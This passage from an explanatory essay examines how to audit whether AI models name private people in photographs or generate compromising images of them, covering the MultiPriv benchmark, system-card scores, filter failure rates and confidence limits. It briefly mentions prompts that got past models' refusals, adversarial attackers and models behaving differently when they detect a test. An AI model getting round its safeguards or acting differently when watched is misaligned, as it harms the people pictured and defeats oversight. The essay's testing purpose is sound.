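The tester also has to decide whether to test the model alone or with the product's filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores for the model without ChatGPT's filters. Those scores are more relevant to developers building products without the filters than to ordinary users, who use the whole system. A full test would report scores with and without the filters, so that readers could tell whether the model refuses a request or a filter blocks it.

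### Telling inability from refusal

The wording of a reply doesn't show whether a model is refusing to identify someone or is unable to, because "I can't" appears in both cases. The simplest way for a tester to find out is to give the model the volunteer's name in a caption, a document or a search result, then ask who is in the picture. If the model still declines, it is refusing, because it already has the answer.

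A developer can run a better test by giving the same photographs to a version of the model without safeguards, which would show which people the model can name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions such a version, called "helpful-only".

Suppose the helpful-only version names 4 of 200 volunteers and the released version names none. The developer could report no failures in 200 attempts, but only four of those attempts tested the refusal. A refusal that failed half the time would still pass all four about 6% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of how reliable the refusal is. The developer should report the four cases separately and find more volunteers whom the model can identify.

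Outsiders rarely get access to a helpful-only version, but they can try to use prompts to get past the released model's refusal, which worked on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to identify the person or the tester may not have found the right wording.

### MultiPriv

*MultiPriv*, a benchmark Sun and colleagues released in November 2025, mostly avoids this problem by giving the model all the information it needs. The researchers invented 40 people and made ten images and a written profile for each, with details such as a face, a home address, a medical report and a flight. They also gathered 1,119 other images, mostly from public datasets. The benchmark covers 36 kinds of personal detail and has 7,414 questions in English and Chinese.

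Four of its nine tasks test whether a model can spot direct identifiers such as faces and names, spot indirect ones such as signs of illness, copy out a detail, and mark where it appears in the picture. The other five test whether the model can connect details to a person. For example, it might read a patient's name on a medical report, find the same name on a vehicle licence, and take the home address from the licence. It also has to judge whether two images concern the same person, infer one detail from another, match known details to the right individual, and link text to pictures.

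Sun and colleagues tested more than 50 models. They first counted each refusal as a failure, then recalculated accuracy using only the questions a model had answered. The table shows both scores for the tasks that ask a model to connect details to a person.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Refused | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 0% | 85% |
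| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 4% | 87% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 9% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 45% | 91% |

The last column suggests that GPT-5 was among the most capable models and refused a lot, even though it has the lowest score in the first column. QvQ-72B also scored fairly low, but it seldom refused and was often wrong, which points to inability.

The 91% probably makes GPT-5 look a little better than it is, because models may decline harder questions more often. The refusal rate is also uncertain, because the researchers give figures between 44% and 50% for GPT-5 in different places. The 50% figure fits the two accuracy scores better.

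Refusal rates varied with both reasoning effort and language. GPT-5 refused 30% of these questions at low effort, 50% at medium and 68% at high. It refused more often in Chinese than in English at medium effort (56% against 43%), but less often at low effort (24% against 35%). A company that tests one setting in one language could easily publish a refusal rate that doesn't apply to most of its users.

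Sun and colleagues interpret the rise in refusals at high effort as more awareness of privacy, but refusals alone can't explain why GPT-5's overall score fell to 10%. If it had refused 68% of questions and still answered 91% of the rest correctly, it would have scored about 29%. Something else, such as wrong or unfinished answers, must also have lowered the score.

*MultiPriv* is a well-made measure of capability. Fixed rules graded 93% of the answers, and where a language model did the grading, its grades closely matched people's. But it has a large gap as a test of good behaviour, because it counts every refusal as protection, even when the request is harmless. For example, someone sorting a late parent's papers would also want a model to match a medical report with a vehicle licence. The benchmark has no harmless versions of its requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. It also leaves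 out web search and agents, and a model that does well on it may still be unable to identify the woman at the crossing.

### Do companies publish scores for naming people?

OpenAI used to publish results from tests of whether its models would identify people in photographs. It reported one for GPT-4V in 2023 and another in April 2025 that compared three models. All three scored 100%, after rounding, on straightforward requests. On adversarial requests, o1 scored 77%, o4-mini 88% and o3 95%. OpenAI didn't say how many photographs it used or whether the people in them were famous, so the 2025 test has the same weakness as the imaginary one with 300 strangers.

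The same card also reports tests of what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, such as guessing a woman's job from her picture or judging which of two people is more dangerous. When asked adversarial versions of these questions, o3 declined 92% of the time and o4-mini 81%. This matters for private people because a model can accuse someone without having any information about them.

More recent system cards don't include a separate score for identification. The image tests for GPT-5.5 Instant and those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company dropped image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning because it measured those harms elsewhere. The card's section on images doesn't mention identification, and the equivalent section for GPT-6 Astra doesn't either.

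OpenAI may have stopped because the straightforward test had become too easy, since it has retired other tests for that reason. But o4-mini still failed 12% of the adversarial requests. OpenAI may still run the test privately.

Anthropic's ban on naming people is stricter, but evidence that its models follow the ban is no easier to find. The contents list of the Claude Opus 5 system card includes topics such as harmful requests, child safety and elections, but not identifying people in pictures. The closest test is a set of long conversations about tracking and surveillance, which Anthropic updated for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. A user could bring up a stranger's photograph in such a conversation, but an overall surveillance score doesn't show how the model responds when someone simply asks who a person is.

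Companies also don't publish how often people ask models to identify private individuals. In 2023, OpenAI examined a sample of real GPT-4V prompts from early testers. A fifth asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, a category that included "who is this?" To estimate how often GPT-5.6 would break the rules in ordinary use, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last reply. This is a good method, but OpenAI left out conversations that contained images, so the test didn't cover requests about strangers' photographs.

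### The ChatGPT Images 2.5 results

In September 2026, OpenAI tested the full safety system around two versions of its new image generator, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It published the share of prompts that got an unsafe image past every check.

| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 (previous version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
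| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| "Other" | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", which also contains religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images. A sexual picture of the classmate might instead belong in the sexual category, and a humiliating one under abuse. There is no separate figure for real people, let alone private ones, so the failure rate for pictures like the one in the canteen could be much higher or much lower than 1.64%.

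OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant, although the new versions look better than the old one. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but the smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages in the "Other" row are 15, 14 and 19 failures among about 914 prompts. For the sexual row, they are one, two and four among 193. If those are the real counts, Sunburst's 0.52% in the sexual row is a single image, and its 1.64% in the "Other" row would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 2.7%.

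OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors, and it published no over-refusal score. Sunburst made a safe image in response to 77% of the prompts, so it didn't reject everything. But those prompts were adversarial, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system refused harmless requests, such as those involving wedding photographs.

### How much can a failure count prove?

Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get a private volunteer's name from a model, and the model never gives it. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, as in the erasure tests. That chance is 5% when p is just under 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

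The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that they are a random sample of the requests the tester cares about, and that the grader catches every failure. It also assumes the company doesn't change the product afterwards. Independence is the easiest assumption to get wrong. If the tester asked ten similar questions about each of 30 people, and the model either has information about a person or doesn't, the test is closer to 30 attempts than 300. The limit then rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

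The other calculation starts from a known failure rate, as with Sora 2's filters. At 1.64% per attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe image in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0164)^50 ≈ 0.56

So a pupil who kept trying would succeed more often than not, though the chance of success could be anywhere from about 37% to 75%, based on the interval from the reconstructed counts.

Like the Sora 2 calculation, the 56% figure assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that nobody suspends the account. It also assumes that the 1.64% rate applies to the pupil's request, which is doubtful because the rate covers a mixed category. If 1.64% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating one prompt 50 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than 56%.

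Measuring the results of repeated attempts is safer than calculating them. For text, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts, lets it adjust its approach between them, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one. The same method would suit requests for a volunteer's name or for a humiliating picture.

Even after 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 1%, and at that rate someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In an update to the GPT-6 Astra card about its alignment tests, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

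### Who could run the audit?

The developer can run the most informative test, because it has the helpful-only version and the tool logs, and can switch filters off. But it also has the most to gain from a good score. Outside experts could check its work, as they already do for other risks. Before o3's release, OpenAI gave early access to outside organisations, including the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. They examined dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, but nobody appears to have been asked to check whether the model would name a stranger.

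Reading the published documents is a weaker form of audit. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable the cards were. The reviewers didn't set out to test the models. Such a review can show that a score is missing, but someone else has to produce the score.

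It would be better if an independent laboratory with experience of research on people ran the test, recruited the volunteers and kept their photographs. The company would provide the released model, a helpful-only version and complete logs, under a contract that bars it from keeping the photographs or training on them. Regulators have a reason to ask for the results, since the EU's new ban on sexual-image tools calls for safeguards that demonstrably work. Journalists and academics could still run smaller tests through the public product, with the advantage that the company wouldn't know about them in advance.

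Volunteers need to know that a tester may upload their face and ask where they live, so a general consent to "AI research" isn't enough. They should be adults, receive payment whatever the result, and be able to withdraw and have their pictures deleted. OpenAI used photographs of employees in its GPT-4V test, but employees may find it hard to say no to their employer. People hiding from a violent partner shouldn't take part, even though the rule matters most to them.

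Tests with search tools could expose volunteers' personal information to outside companies. A tester can avoid this with a fake search engine that returns prepared pages and records the model's searches. The fake has to be convincing, which seems achievable. OpenAI built a simulator of outside tools for testing coding agents, and when another model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one, it was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

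Nobody should make a sexual or degrading picture of a volunteer to test a filter. A test like Sora 2's, which generated unsafe videos before filtering them, would create the images the rule is meant to prevent. Testers can use invented adult faces instead, because a rule against undressing people applies the same way to everyone. They shouldn't generate sexual images of children even with invented faces, but they can check whether the system blocks the request before generating any image.

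When a model gives a wrong name, the name may belong to a real person who did not volunteer for the test. The laboratory should count the error but leave the name out of its report.
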